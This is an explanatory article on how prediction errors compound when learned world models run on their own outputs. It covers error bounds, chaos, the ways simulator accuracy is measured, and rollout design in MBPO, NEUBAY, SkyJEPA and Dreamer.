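# Compounding error and drift in long rollouts of learned world models

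## How a learned simulator runs on its own predictions

A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes, usually in response to an action. The environment can be a robot arm, a video game, a road or the Earth's atmosphere. Given the present state and an action, the network estimates the next state. It then uses that estimate and another action to estimate the state after that, and so on for as many steps as the user wants.

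Such a simulator would be most useful where real results are slow to appear. A new rule for releasing water from a dam, or a change in farming practice, may take months or years to show its effects. A simulator that ran those years in an afternoon would let people judge the options now. One run is rarely enough, so speed matters. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, notes that an automated design search may need thousands of simulations, and conventional physics solvers can be too slow for that. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes robot and driving systems that already rank options this way on a smaller scale, scoring candidate actions by simulating their consequences. Whether the method works over years depends largely on what happens to the network's errors once it runs on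 its own output.

### From one step to many

For example, a network might have to predict tomorrow's water level in a reservoir behind a dam. The state is this morning's level, and the action is how far the operator opens the gate. The network's designers have ten years of daily records, in which the level always stayed between 40 and 60 metres.

In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write the general case as a probability distribution, p(s′, o′, r | s, a). Given the present state s and an action a, it assigns a probability to each combination of next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r, the score that an agent tries to raise. The reservoir needs only s′. Some researchers use "world model" more broadly, for any compressed model of how the physical world changes, which still includes models that predict the next state.

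Training goes through the records one day at a time. The network receives Monday's measured level and gate setting and predicts Tuesday's level. If the prediction is 10 centimetres too high, the training algorithm adjusts the network slightly. The next example then starts from Tuesday's *measured* level, not the faulty prediction. In this method, called teacher forcing, the true values keep forcing the network back to the real sequence. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, credit it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

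But nobody has measured next March's level, so to simulate it the network must start Wednesday's prediction from its own prediction for Tuesday, Thursday's from its prediction for Wednesday, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps in it is its horizon. A year takes 365 daily steps or 8,760 hourly ones, so a horizon is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a step.

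Suppose each daily prediction is 10 centimetres too high and nothing corrects the error. After 30 days, a simulated level that should have stayed at 58 metres has reached 61, higher than any in the records. The network still predicts the next day's level, but no training example included a level that high to constrain the prediction. Researchers call this difference between true training inputs and self-generated ones the train-test mismatch, or exposure bias.

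Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the problem for networks that generate text one word at a time, and tried to fix it during training. At each word, they chose at random whether the network received the true previous word or its own prediction, and they made its own prediction more likely as training went on. On image captions, this mixture raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that received only its own predictions from the beginning scored 11.2. Early in training, a network's output is close to random, so it has little to learn from.

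Lamb and colleagues looked for the mismatch in the network's internal activations. After 500 steps, a speech-synthesis model's activations when free-running lay in a clearly different region from its activations under teacher forcing. The evidence comes partly from two-dimensional maps, which distort distances, but it is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' account. Later designers have found ways to prepare networks for imperfect inputs with less computation. GameNGen's developers, for example, added noise to past frames.

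### How fast the error can grow

Let E(t) be the distance between the simulated state and the true state after t steps. To bound the next error, bring in a third quantity: what the network *would* have predicted from the true state. Two gaps then separate simulation from truth. One lies between the network's prediction from the wrong state and its prediction from the right one. If the network stretches distances by a factor of at most L, this gap is at most L × E(t). The other is the ordinary one-step error, at most e. Adding them gives

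E(t+1) ≤ L × E(t) + e.

With a perfect starting measurement, E(0) = 0. The error is then at most e after one step, e + Le after two, e + Le + L²e after three, and after H steps

E(H) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eH when L = 1.

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Asadi, Misra and Littman proved a version of the bound that also covers random environments, where the distance is between probability distributions. This generalises a slightly looser bound for deterministic systems from Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell's *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (2015). L, the Lipschitz constant, can be the smaller of the stretching factors of the network and the real environment.

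Set the one-step error e at 0.01, on a scale where an error of 1 makes the prediction useless:

| L | Bound after 100 steps | Steps until the bound reaches 1 | The same, with e halved to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.1 | never | never |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.1 | about 1,378 | 26 | 32 |

The one-step error is the same in every row, but the outcomes differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. A reservoir probably belongs near the top, because when the simulated level is too high, the simulation also spills more water, which removes part of the error. A pencil balanced on its point belongs at the bottom, where halving the one-step error gives the simulation six more steps before its accumulated error reaches the same size. This is why some reinforcement-learning systems (programs that learn by trial and reward) keep their rollouts short and start each one from a recorded real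 state.

The formula gives an upper bound on the error, often a very loose one. If a system's state must stay between 0 and 1, a bound of 1,378 is uninformative. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is exact for deterministic linear models, but most environments of interest are far from linear. Comparing two bounds is also risky. *Cycle-World* (2026) applies the same geometric bound to video models, adds a term for an imperfect start, and concludes that its training method drifts less because its upper bound is smaller. A smaller upper bound is consistent with less drift but does not establish it.

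L varies from state to state. *Imagine to Act* (2026), which studies a model that predicts computer screens, replaces L with the Jacobian, the table of local slopes at the current state. The new error is then roughly the Jacobian times the old error, plus fresh error from the current step. A rollout can magnify errors in one stretch and shrink them in the next, and errors of opposite sign can cancel.

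*SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of world models for quadrotor drones, measures the effect of recursion directly by dividing a rollout's error by the same model's error under teacher forcing. A ratio above 1 means recursion has added error. The study's model predicts in a latent state, a compact internal code, and at long horizons its ratio stayed lower than that of a model predicting the drone's state directly. In the first few steps the ratio sometimes fell below 1, which *SkyJEPA* attributes to local differences between the two runs.

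One-step error is therefore a poor guide on its own, although ordinary training minimises it. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound that ties planning performance more closely to a model's ability to recover from its own errors than to its one-step accuracy.

### Amplified errors, unfamiliar inputs and lost facts

Rollouts go wrong for at least three reasons, which call for different repairs.

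Amplification is the effect of L. It can occur without any defect in the training data, and it can ruin a simulation even when the one-step error is tiny.

Unfamiliar inputs break the assumptions behind the bound instead. Asadi and colleagues require the one-step error to stay below e in *every* state, but engineers measure it on states from the records. At 61 metres, the reservoir network may be wrong by a metre a day. The derivation above has the same problem. It uses the one-step error only at true states, but it also needs L to hold between the true state and the simulated one, and no data constrain the network's slopes at unfamiliar levels.

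In *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that enlarging the training set did not by itself make video world models more resistant to drift, the gradual slide of a rollout away from realistic states. A plausible explanation is that the added real footage still contains none of the damaged frames that the model will meet in its own rollouts. They also found that the effective rank of the internal activations (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary) dropped sharply just as drift set in.

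A rollout can also go wrong because the model loses information. A video model predicts the next frame from a context window, a limited stretch of past frames. If a player walks past a red door and turns back after the door has left the window, nothing in the input records its colour. According to *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), the object tends to go missing, appear twice, change its attributes or be replaced by a lookalike. This can happen even when each frame is sharp and the motion is smooth. Feeding the model true frames would not necessarily fix the problem, since those frames may not show the door either.

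*Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the error of a long generated video into four parts. Three of them also arise in models that produce all frames at once. The fourth, the "memory bottleneck", arises only in models that generate a video piece by piece. It measures how much information older frames add about the next ones once everything in the model's window is known. Wang and colleagues proved that these models cannot avoid it in general, although a wider window or a good summary of the past can reduce it.

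According to *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* (2025), a model that retains more of its past also retains more of its past errors, but masking or blurring the past to stop errors from spreading makes the model forget. Wang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in experiments on Minecraft and on DMLab, a set of 3D mazes. Text models can show it too. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted an invented fact in the model's state. The fact persisted in a recursive rollout, but its influence faded in a version that reasoned through intermediate steps without feeding predicted states back in.

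### A perfect model that still loses the thread

The logistic map, a single equation, illustrates both the damage these failures do and its limits. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Biologists have used it as a crude population model, where x is the population as a fraction of its largest possible size.

One run starts at 0.2 and another at 0.200001. After 10 steps they are at 0.148 and 0.149, after 18 steps at 0.23 and 0.54, and after 20 steps at 0.82 and 0.03. From then on, one run is no help in predicting the other. Both runs use the exact equation, so the one-step error is always zero and the divergence comes entirely from the starting gap of one millionth.

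The map also shows that a worst-case L can overestimate how fast errors grow. The slope of 4x(1 − x) has size 4 at the ends of the range and 0 in the middle. If errors grew by a factor of 4 at every step, an error of a millionth would reach 1 in about 10 steps. Over a long run the typical factor is 2, which gives about 20 steps, as observed. The logarithm of this typical factor is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. A starting measurement ten times as accurate would delay the split between the two runs by only three or four steps.

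Yet if both runs continue for a million steps, the histograms of their positions are almost identical. Each run spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, about 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.4 and 0.5. Nearly every starting value gives the same result. We can therefore easily predict the share of time the system spends near zero, even though we can't in practice predict its position at step 1,000.

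### Four meanings of "accurate"

So a claim that a simulator stays accurate for a thousand steps can mean several things, and they come apart.

*Trajectory accuracy* is the step-by-step match between a rollout and what really happened. The two runs above stop matching after about 20 steps. *Statistical accuracy* is agreement in averages, variability and frequencies over a long run, and by this measure the two runs agree almost perfectly. Climate emulators that run for a simulated century are built for statistical accuracy, since nobody expects them to predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead.

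*Plausibility* means only that a rollout looks realistic. A run of the map from 0.3 is plausible but useless as a forecast for a system that started at 0.2.

*Response accuracy* is whether the prediction changes correctly when an action or an outside condition changes. If the 4 in the equation is changed to 3.2, the true system settles into an alternation between about 0.51 and 0.80 from nearly every start. A network trained only on data at the setting 4 might reproduce the old histogram flawlessly and keep producing it after the change, and testing its statistical accuracy at the old setting would not reveal this error.

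The dam operator needs response accuracy above all. She needs to know how much more often the reservoir would run dry under one release rule than under another, which is a difference between two sets of statistics. She doesn't need to know the water level on a given morning six years from now.

Work on images and video mostly reports four numbers:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares a generated frame with the true frame pixel by pixel; higher is better.
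- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the same two frames by the features that a trained vision network extracts from them; lower is better.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the features of a whole set of generated images with those of a set of real ones; lower is better.
- FVD (Fréchet video distance) does the same for video clips, so it also registers unnatural motion; lower is better.

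PSNR and LPIPS compare a predicted frame with the true one, so they help measure trajectory accuracy. FID and FVD need only a collection of real footage for comparison, so they mainly measure plausibility and, to a small extent, statistical accuracy. Researchers often track FID and FVD along a rollout to detect drift. Wang and colleagues computed FVD on successive 16-frame clips from four video generators and found that it rose as the videos went on. *HorizonDrive* (2026), which simulates driving scenes, reports an FID that held steady over 19 successive chunks of video while a rival method's got steadily worse. A steady FID is good evidence against visual decay, but it doesn't show whether the simulated car ahead braked when a real one would have. To test that, an experimenter has to change the action and know, from a real trial or a trusted simulator, what should have changed as a result.

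## Physics-simulator tasks, where the error can be measured exactly

A physics simulator records the state exactly, which is rarely possible in the real world. MuJoCo, which most of the experiments below use, calculates the position and velocity of every joint of a simulated robot. Researchers can run the same fixed list of actions through MuJoCo and a learned model, then plot the distance between the two results at every step. These are favourable conditions for a long rollout, although the motions last only seconds.

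### Why some errors level off

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) compares how the system, the data and the model affect error growth. The main test system has three state variables and one action. Each new state is a linear function of the previous state, plus the effect of the action and a little noise. A single number, the pole, determines whether the system is stable. Disturbances eventually die away if the pole's magnitude is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1.

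The system's pole affected the error more than any other factor tested. When the pole was well below 1, the error rose for a few steps and then levelled off. As it approached 1, accuracy worsened quickly, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. Changing the network's depth or the size of the training set had little effect on this system. The error also did not compound faster when the state grew from 3 variables to 81, provided the researchers rescaled the system to limit how strongly it magnified its inputs.

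This agrees with the error recursion, which bounds the error when L is below 1. But part of the plateau arises because Lambert and colleagues randomly redrew the effect of the actions for every run, so no network could learn what a push would do. With the actions set to zero, the error fell about a hundredfold.

A flat error curve doesn't mean that a model is good. One comparison model predicted zero for every variable at every step. Its error can't compound, because it never uses its own output as input. It competed strongly with the other models at long horizons, but it was useless for steering a robot. In most of the simulated tasks where the error levelled off, it levelled off when predictions were "already useless for control purposes", as Lambert and colleagues put it. They left open the possibility that for some systems the error levels off low enough for long rollouts to help.

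They also trained models on flights of a real 27-gram quadrotor, most lasting one to five seconds. Models trained on less frequent measurements were more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. Fewer, longer steps can therefore help, as long as the controller can tolerate them.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

One way to limit error that grows with the horizon is to keep the horizon short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with an algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In MBPO, the agent acts in the real environment (here, MuJoCo) and stores each state it visits. The algorithm repeatedly draws one of these states at random, runs the learned model from it for k steps under the current policy, and trains the policy on the simulated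 result.

Branched rollouts start from stored states. These states already include late stages of the task, so a task of 1,000 steps doesn't need a rollout of 1,000 steps.

The case for a small k rests on a bound. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. Let ε_π measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's one-step error under the current policy. Up to a constant factor, the policy's true score can fall below its score in the branched rollouts by at most

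γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m/(1 − γ).

The first two terms shrink as k grows, since a longer branch depends less on where the old policy happened to go. The last term grows because every simulated step adds model error. Extending the branch from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first two terms by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) altogether and raises the last by ε_m/(1 − γ). An extra step therefore improves the bound only while

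γ^k ε_π > ε_m.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the bound gives a best rollout length of 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of 0.09. For errors of 0.1 or above, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

An earlier version of the bound always favored a rollout length of zero. It assumed that model error rises by 2ε_π when the policy changes, which outweighs any benefit of a longer rollout. Janner and colleagues measured this rise and found that it shrank as they trained the model on more data. When they replaced the assumption with the measured rate, the bound favored short rollouts, at least in theory.

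The researchers chose the actual rollout length, k, by experiment. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased k from 1 to 15 steps during training. A Hopper step lasts 8 milliseconds, so the longest of these rollouts covers 0.12 seconds. Keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. At 200 steps (1.6 seconds), the model was still accurate enough to use, but the policy learned less well than with shorter rollouts. At 500 steps (4 seconds), the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. When the researchers ran one 450-step hopping sequence through the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread apart and the rhythm of the hops faded.

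Even with these brief rollouts, MBPO needed only 300,000 real steps on Ant, a four-legged robot, to match what the same policy-learning algorithm achieved in 3 million steps without a model. A policy can learn to exploit a model's errors, but on Hopper the policy's scores in the model and in MuJoCo remained highly correlated.

MBPO's world model is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different random resamplings of the same data. The networks should give similar predictions where data are plentiful but may differ where data are scarce, so their disagreement roughly indicates the model's uncertainty. MBPO picks a network at random for each step but uses the same rollout length k everywhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) keeps the branched rollouts but adapts them to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

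### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the fixed limit on rollout length. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new during training. Most offline methods are deliberately pessimistic. They penalise actions that the recordings don't cover, and those that use a world model usually keep its rollouts short.

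NEUBAY instead treats each network in the ensemble as one possible version of the world. It trains a policy with memory to do well on average across these versions, in the hope that the policy will infer which one it is in once it starts acting. This approach means dropping the penalties. The learning algorithm estimates an action's value by adding up the rewards along a rollout, plus a learned estimate of all later rewards. Without the penalties, that learned estimate tends to be much too high for unfamiliar actions.

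The value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout has weight γ^H, so a longer rollout reduces its influence. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 95% after 5 steps and less than 1% after 500. Ni and colleagues assume that several hundred simulated rewards are less biased than the estimate they replace.

To make such rollouts usable, they train 100 networks; they report that MBPO used five. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and uses the same network throughout. At every step, the algorithm measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of all 100 mean predictions, and it stops the rollout if this exceeds a threshold. By default, the threshold is the largest standard deviation found in the recorded data.

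Disagreement between the networks is a useful but fallible gauge of accumulated error. On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the two had a rank correlation of 0.80. But networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake, and their disagreement won't reveal it.

### What the linear bound leaves out

NEUBAY's other safeguard is layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations at every step. Suppose the last hidden layer has d activations. After normalisation, the list of activations always has length √d, and the next operation, which sets negative values to zero, can only shorten it. The network multiplies the result by its output weights W to get the *change* in the state. The predicted change in one step is therefore at most √d‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that the weights can stretch a vector. Adding up H such changes gives

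‖ŝ(H) − s(0)‖ ≤ H√d‖W‖,

where s(0) is the starting state and ŝ(H) is the mean prediction after H steps.

The bound grows linearly with H, not exponentially, but it limits how far the prediction can move from its starting point and does not directly limit its distance from the true state. A model that predicts a motionless robot satisfies the bound even if the real robot moves far away. The bound does not depend on one-step error, so it would hold equally well for an untrained network with the same ‖W‖.

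A limit on speed gives a bound on error, because two things that both move slowly can't separate quickly. If the real robot and the simulated one start in the same place and each move at most 5 centimetres per step, their positions differ by at most 50 metres after 500 steps. That bound is too loose to help anyone steer the robot.

Layer normalisation does prevent numerical explosion. Ni and colleagues ran 200 rollouts on the HalfCheetah dataset without the uncertainty cut-off. The predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps without layer normalisation, but stayed within bounds with it. When the cut-off is in use, this gives it a chance to stop a rollout before the errors become large.

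### Do long rollouts beat short ones?

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, NEUBAY's longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps, and the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. A 512-step rollout covers about 4 seconds of simulated time in Hopper or 26 seconds in HalfCheetah, whose steps are longer.

The scores below are averages over each group of datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100. The comparison method in each row is the best-scoring one with a world model and built-in pessimism.

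| Group of datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic rival |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, an ant robot in a maze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is close behind on the D4RL tasks and far behind in the mazes, where the recordings cover few of the possible movements and the robot constantly makes contact with the ground. It had the best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, but only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did comparatively well on recordings of poor behaviour and on those that covered a moderate range of situations.

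The strongest evidence for long rollouts comes from changing the threshold. When Ni and colleagues lowered it from the maximum disagreement to the 90th percentile, rollouts became shorter and the D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered the score only to 65.9.

This doesn't show that Janner and colleagues were wrong. The shortened rollouts failed because the estimate of later rewards became far too high, and NEUBAY has no penalties to limit it. Pessimistic methods have such penalties and score well with short rollouts. MBPO's agent also keeps collecting real experience, which can correct an inflated estimate. On one Hopper dataset, restoring a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8, although the best penalty size differed between tasks.

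Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment. This is common practice, and the competing methods do it too, but it wouldn't be possible where real trials are unavailable. The results show that a policy can learn from rollouts of hundreds of steps if each rollout stops when the model reaches unfamiliar states, but not that step 500 of a rollout matches what the robot would really have done.

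### When flat curves hide lost information

Policy scores measure trajectory accuracy only indirectly. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares models' predictions directly, without using policies. It includes ten simple MuJoCo scenes, such as a swinging pendulum, a rolling body and a bouncing ball. The physics is deterministic, and the models receive every position, orientation and velocity needed to calculate the next state.

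The researchers trained four kinds of model on the same randomly collected episodes. The first was the recurrent network from Dreamer, which predicts in a latent state. The second was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The third was a diffusion model, which generates states by gradually removing noise. The fourth, MoSim, learned how fast the state was changing and calculated the motion from that. Each model received 10 true steps and then predicted the next 90, given only the actions.

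MoSim was very accurate on some of the physics tasks. Its mean squared error on a rotating body was about 0.0000001, compared with 0.0012 for the diffusion model and 0.084 for Dreamer's network. It did badly on the Atari game Pong, where its error was about eight times the diffusion model's. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that learns rates of change is better suited to smooth physical motion than to the abrupt jumps of a video game.

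The models' ranking became less clear when Li and colleagues extended the horizon on three tasks. MoSim's error started low and then grew exponentially, while the other three models' error curves were much flatter. Li and colleagues suggest, as "one plausible explanation", that the other models gradually lose information about the particular run and rely instead on the general dynamics they have learned.

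That is plausible, and it would mean that the flat curves don't show accurate prediction. A model that has lost the information about where the ball started can still predict a typical position. Its error will stay near the normal spread of positions, much like that of the all-zero model in Lambert and colleagues' tests. But error also levels off when a stable system damps out old mistakes, and then the model may have kept all the information that matters. These cases can't be told apart from the curves alone. On the spinning-object task the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

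We could tell these cases apart by starting two rollouts from different states. If the predicted paths merge, the model has lost information, unless the true paths merge too and there is no difference left to preserve. Exponential error growth is also ambiguous, because even a perfect model of a chaotic system, such as the logistic map, produces it when the starting state is slightly wrong.

### A quadrotor model with physics built in

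In *SkyJEPA*, after 60 steps (3 seconds of flight), the ratio of rollout error to teacher-forced error reached about 1.4 for the latent model and 2.4 for the model that predicts the drone's state directly. The direct model's ratio passed 1 after about 12 steps.

The latent model has only about 9,000 parameters. It compresses the last half-second of states and motor commands into a latent state and predicts how that state will change. During training it runs on its own predictions for 20 steps, or one second, and the training algorithm compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the true flight. Another term in the training objective stops the network from giving every situation the same latent state, which would make prediction trivial. The data came from 20,000 simulated flights by 500 variants of the drone with different masses, motors and drag.

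A controller needs positions and angles, however, so a second network has to translate the latent states. It doesn't predict the position itself. It predicts corrections to the drone's acceleration and rotation, and ordinary equations of motion do the rest. This makes a large difference to the average error in open-loop tests, where the model receives no new measurements after the start:

| Model | Position error | Orientation error |
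|---|---|---|
| Direct state prediction | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| Latent prediction, ordinary decoder | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Latent prediction, equations of motion | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

Most of the improvement appears when the equations are added. A different latent model, trained to reconstruct the drone's state, reached 1.53 metres with the same equations, so the choice of latent training mattered much less. The comparison doesn't include a direct predictor combined with the equations, so it is hard to say how much the latent state contributes to the final result. The lower ratio is easier to attribute to the latent model, though some of that advantage may come from training on 20-step rollouts.

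On a real drone, the controller plans only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead, far less than the full 3 seconds. It simulates 512 possible command sequences and combines them into a plan that favours the best. It carries out only the first command before taking new measurements and planning again. Over five outdoor courses, with top speeds of up to 7.2 metres per second, the drone's average position error was between 0.24 and 0.45 metres, compared with 0.39 to 0.61 metres when the controller used the direct model. Both models were trained only on simulated flights.

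## Dreamer: learning from short imagined futures

Most of the models in the physics experiments received exact positions and velocities. An agent with a camera has only images, and a single image doesn't show how fast a ball is moving or what lies around a corner. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have been developing since 2019, is a family of agents that learn a world model from images and then train a policy on the model's predictions. The third version learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, even though each rollout it learned from covered less than a second of play.

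### A memory, a guess and a correction

The first three versions of Dreamer use a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced for an earlier agent called PlaNet. The RSSM's latent state consists of a memory, h, which the network updates deterministically, and a random sample, z, drawn from a probability distribution.

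Suppose a robot in a maze has just turned a corner. In the notation of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper that introduced DreamerV3, one step goes as follows:

1. The network updates its memory from the previous memory, random state and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). The memory now reflects the turn.
2. From the memory alone, it predicts a distribution for the random part: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t). This is its guess before the image arrives. It might give a 70% chance to a corridor and 30% to a dead end.
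3. The image x_t arrives, and an encoder network calculates a corrected distribution from the memory and the image together: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t). If the image shows a dead end, nearly all the probability moves there.
4. From h_t and z_t, further networks predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

The network has to reproduce the image from the latent state, so the latent state must keep what the image shows. A second part of the training objective pulls the guess towards the correction. A third part, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the correction towards the guess, which makes the latent state easier to predict. Both pulls stop once the gap between the guess and the correction falls below about 1.44 bits. Without this cutoff, the network could make its guesses perfect by leaving almost everything out of the latent state.

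Hafner and colleagues found that PlaNet needed both the fixed calculation and the random part of its state. With only the fixed calculation, a model can predict just one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. With only random states, a model has trouble retaining information over many steps, because all of it must pass through a new random draw at each step.

### Running without images

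A rollout has no images, so the model skips the correction in step 3 and takes z from its guess. When images are available, a wrong guess about the corner lasts for one step, but in a rollout the model might sample "corridor", feed that into its memory, and predict everything afterwards as if the corridor were there. Small errors in the robot's position also go uncorrected.

Even a perfect RSSM would often predict the wrong turn of the maze, because its past observations don't show which one is right. Running it many times would give the range of possibilities, but Dreamer follows only one sampled future from each starting point, according to *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026). The paper tries several changes to this procedure. In a simulated game of tag, its version scored 4.5% higher than standard Dreamer, and its scores varied less.

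The random part of the RSSM also has a version of the train-test mismatch. Ordinary training only teaches it to predict one step ahead from a corrected state. If those predictions were perfect, many-step predictions would be too, but a network of limited size can't make them perfect, and the parameters that work best for one step are generally not the best for twenty. Hafner and colleagues therefore tried "latent overshooting", which also trains predictions made several steps ahead. It improved several other models, but neither the final version of PlaNet nor Dreamer needed it.

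*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the first Dreamer paper, tested how far ahead the model could predict. The model received 5 images from each of two recordings it had not trained on, then predicted the next 45 steps, a few seconds at most, from the recorded actions alone. The paper describes the predictions as accurate. DreamerV3's developers repeated the test in a 3D maze and on a four-legged robot, again with 5 images and 45 predicted frames. These open-loop tests run about three times as far as the rollouts used for training. But the published evidence is a few strips of pictures, with no plot of error against horizon, and readers can't tell how typical the examples are.

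### A value function in place of a long rollout

Like MBPO, Dreamer starts each rollout from a recorded state and stops soon afterwards, so its policy doesn't need the model to run for 45 steps. A separate network, the value function v(s), then estimates the total discounted reward that the current policy would collect from the last state onward.

Number the imagined states from 0, the recorded start, to H, the horizon. The estimated return R_t from state t is

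R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ) v(s_{t+1}) + λ R_{t+1}],  with R_H = v(s_H).

Here r_t is the imagined reward, γ is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the rollout. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one imagined reward and then the value function, while at λ = 1 it uses every imagined reward up to the horizon and then the value function. The first Dreamer set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95.

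Take a rollout of three steps with imagined rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Let the value function give 8, 9 and 10 for the three states that follow the start. The calculation runs backwards:

- R₃ = 10
- R₂ = 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- R₁ = 1 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 9.9) ≈ 10.756
- R₀ = 0 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 10.756) ≈ 10.51

The imagined reward contributes only 0.94 of the final 10.51. The rest comes from the value function.

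The first Dreamer used a horizon of 15 steps for control tasks and 10 for Atari games and 3D mazes. In the control tasks, each action lasted two simulator steps, so a 15-step rollout covered 30 of the 1,000 simulator steps in an episode, or less than a second. If the agent earned a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total would be 100. With Dreamer's settings, about 10 of that would come from the rewards in a 15-step rollout and about 90 from the value function.

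In 2020, DreamerV2 replaced the continuous numbers in z with discrete codes, and DreamerV3 kept them. DreamerV3's paper gives a horizon of 16, which seems to include the starting state, leaving the same 15 predictions. DreamerV3 also raised the discount factor to 0.997, so if reward is steady, more than 95% of its discounted total comes from beyond the horizon. NEUBAY made the opposite choice, running its rollouts for hundreds of steps to reduce the influence of its value estimate.

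The value function learns about distant rewards because the rollouts overlap. Suppose a reward lies 40 steps after some state A. Rollouts that start within 15 steps of the reward reach it, so the states there get high values. Rollouts that start 30 steps before the reward end among those states, so their starting states get high values too. After enough training, the estimate at A also rises. Each rollout starts from a recorded state, so errors in predicted states don't carry over into the next rollout, but errors in the value estimates can still pass from one rollout to another.

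### Dreamer with and without its value function

Hafner and colleagues tested this design on simulated control tasks, using a range of horizons. They compared Dreamer with a version that had no value function and only added up the imagined rewards before the horizon. They also compared it with PlaNet, which learns the same kind of world model but has no value function or trained policy. PlaNet instead makes a new plan at every step, like the quadrotor's controller.

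With the value function, Dreamer performed well even at short horizons, and its score depended much less on the horizon. At a horizon of 20, it beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other 4. The alternatives did well only on tasks where the right action brings reward almost immediately, such as walking. They failed on tasks such as swinging up an acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to build up momentum first.

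The scores for PlaNet and Dreamer after 5 million simulator steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, show how much the way a model is used can matter.

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 945 | 962 |
| Hopper, hopping | 0.4 | 369 |
| Acrobot, swinging up | 3 | 365 |
| Cart and pole, swinging up, rare rewards | 0.6 | 812 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 333 | 823 |

Some of this gap comes from Dreamer's trained policy, and some from the different data each agent collected. The version without a value function is the cleaner comparison, and it was also short-sighted.

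### Long tasks without long predictions

Dreamer's model has to be roughly right for about 15 steps, starting from states like those in the agent's records, and the value function has to rank the states at the end roughly correctly. An agent's success over thousands of steps is therefore no evidence that its model can predict thousands of steps ahead. A model whose predictions became useless at step 50 could train the same policy, because training never runs it that far.

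The value function estimates total reward under the current policy, not the events that produce it. Two futures with the same total reward have the same value, even if one contains a flood and the other a drought. If the policy changes, the estimate has to change too.

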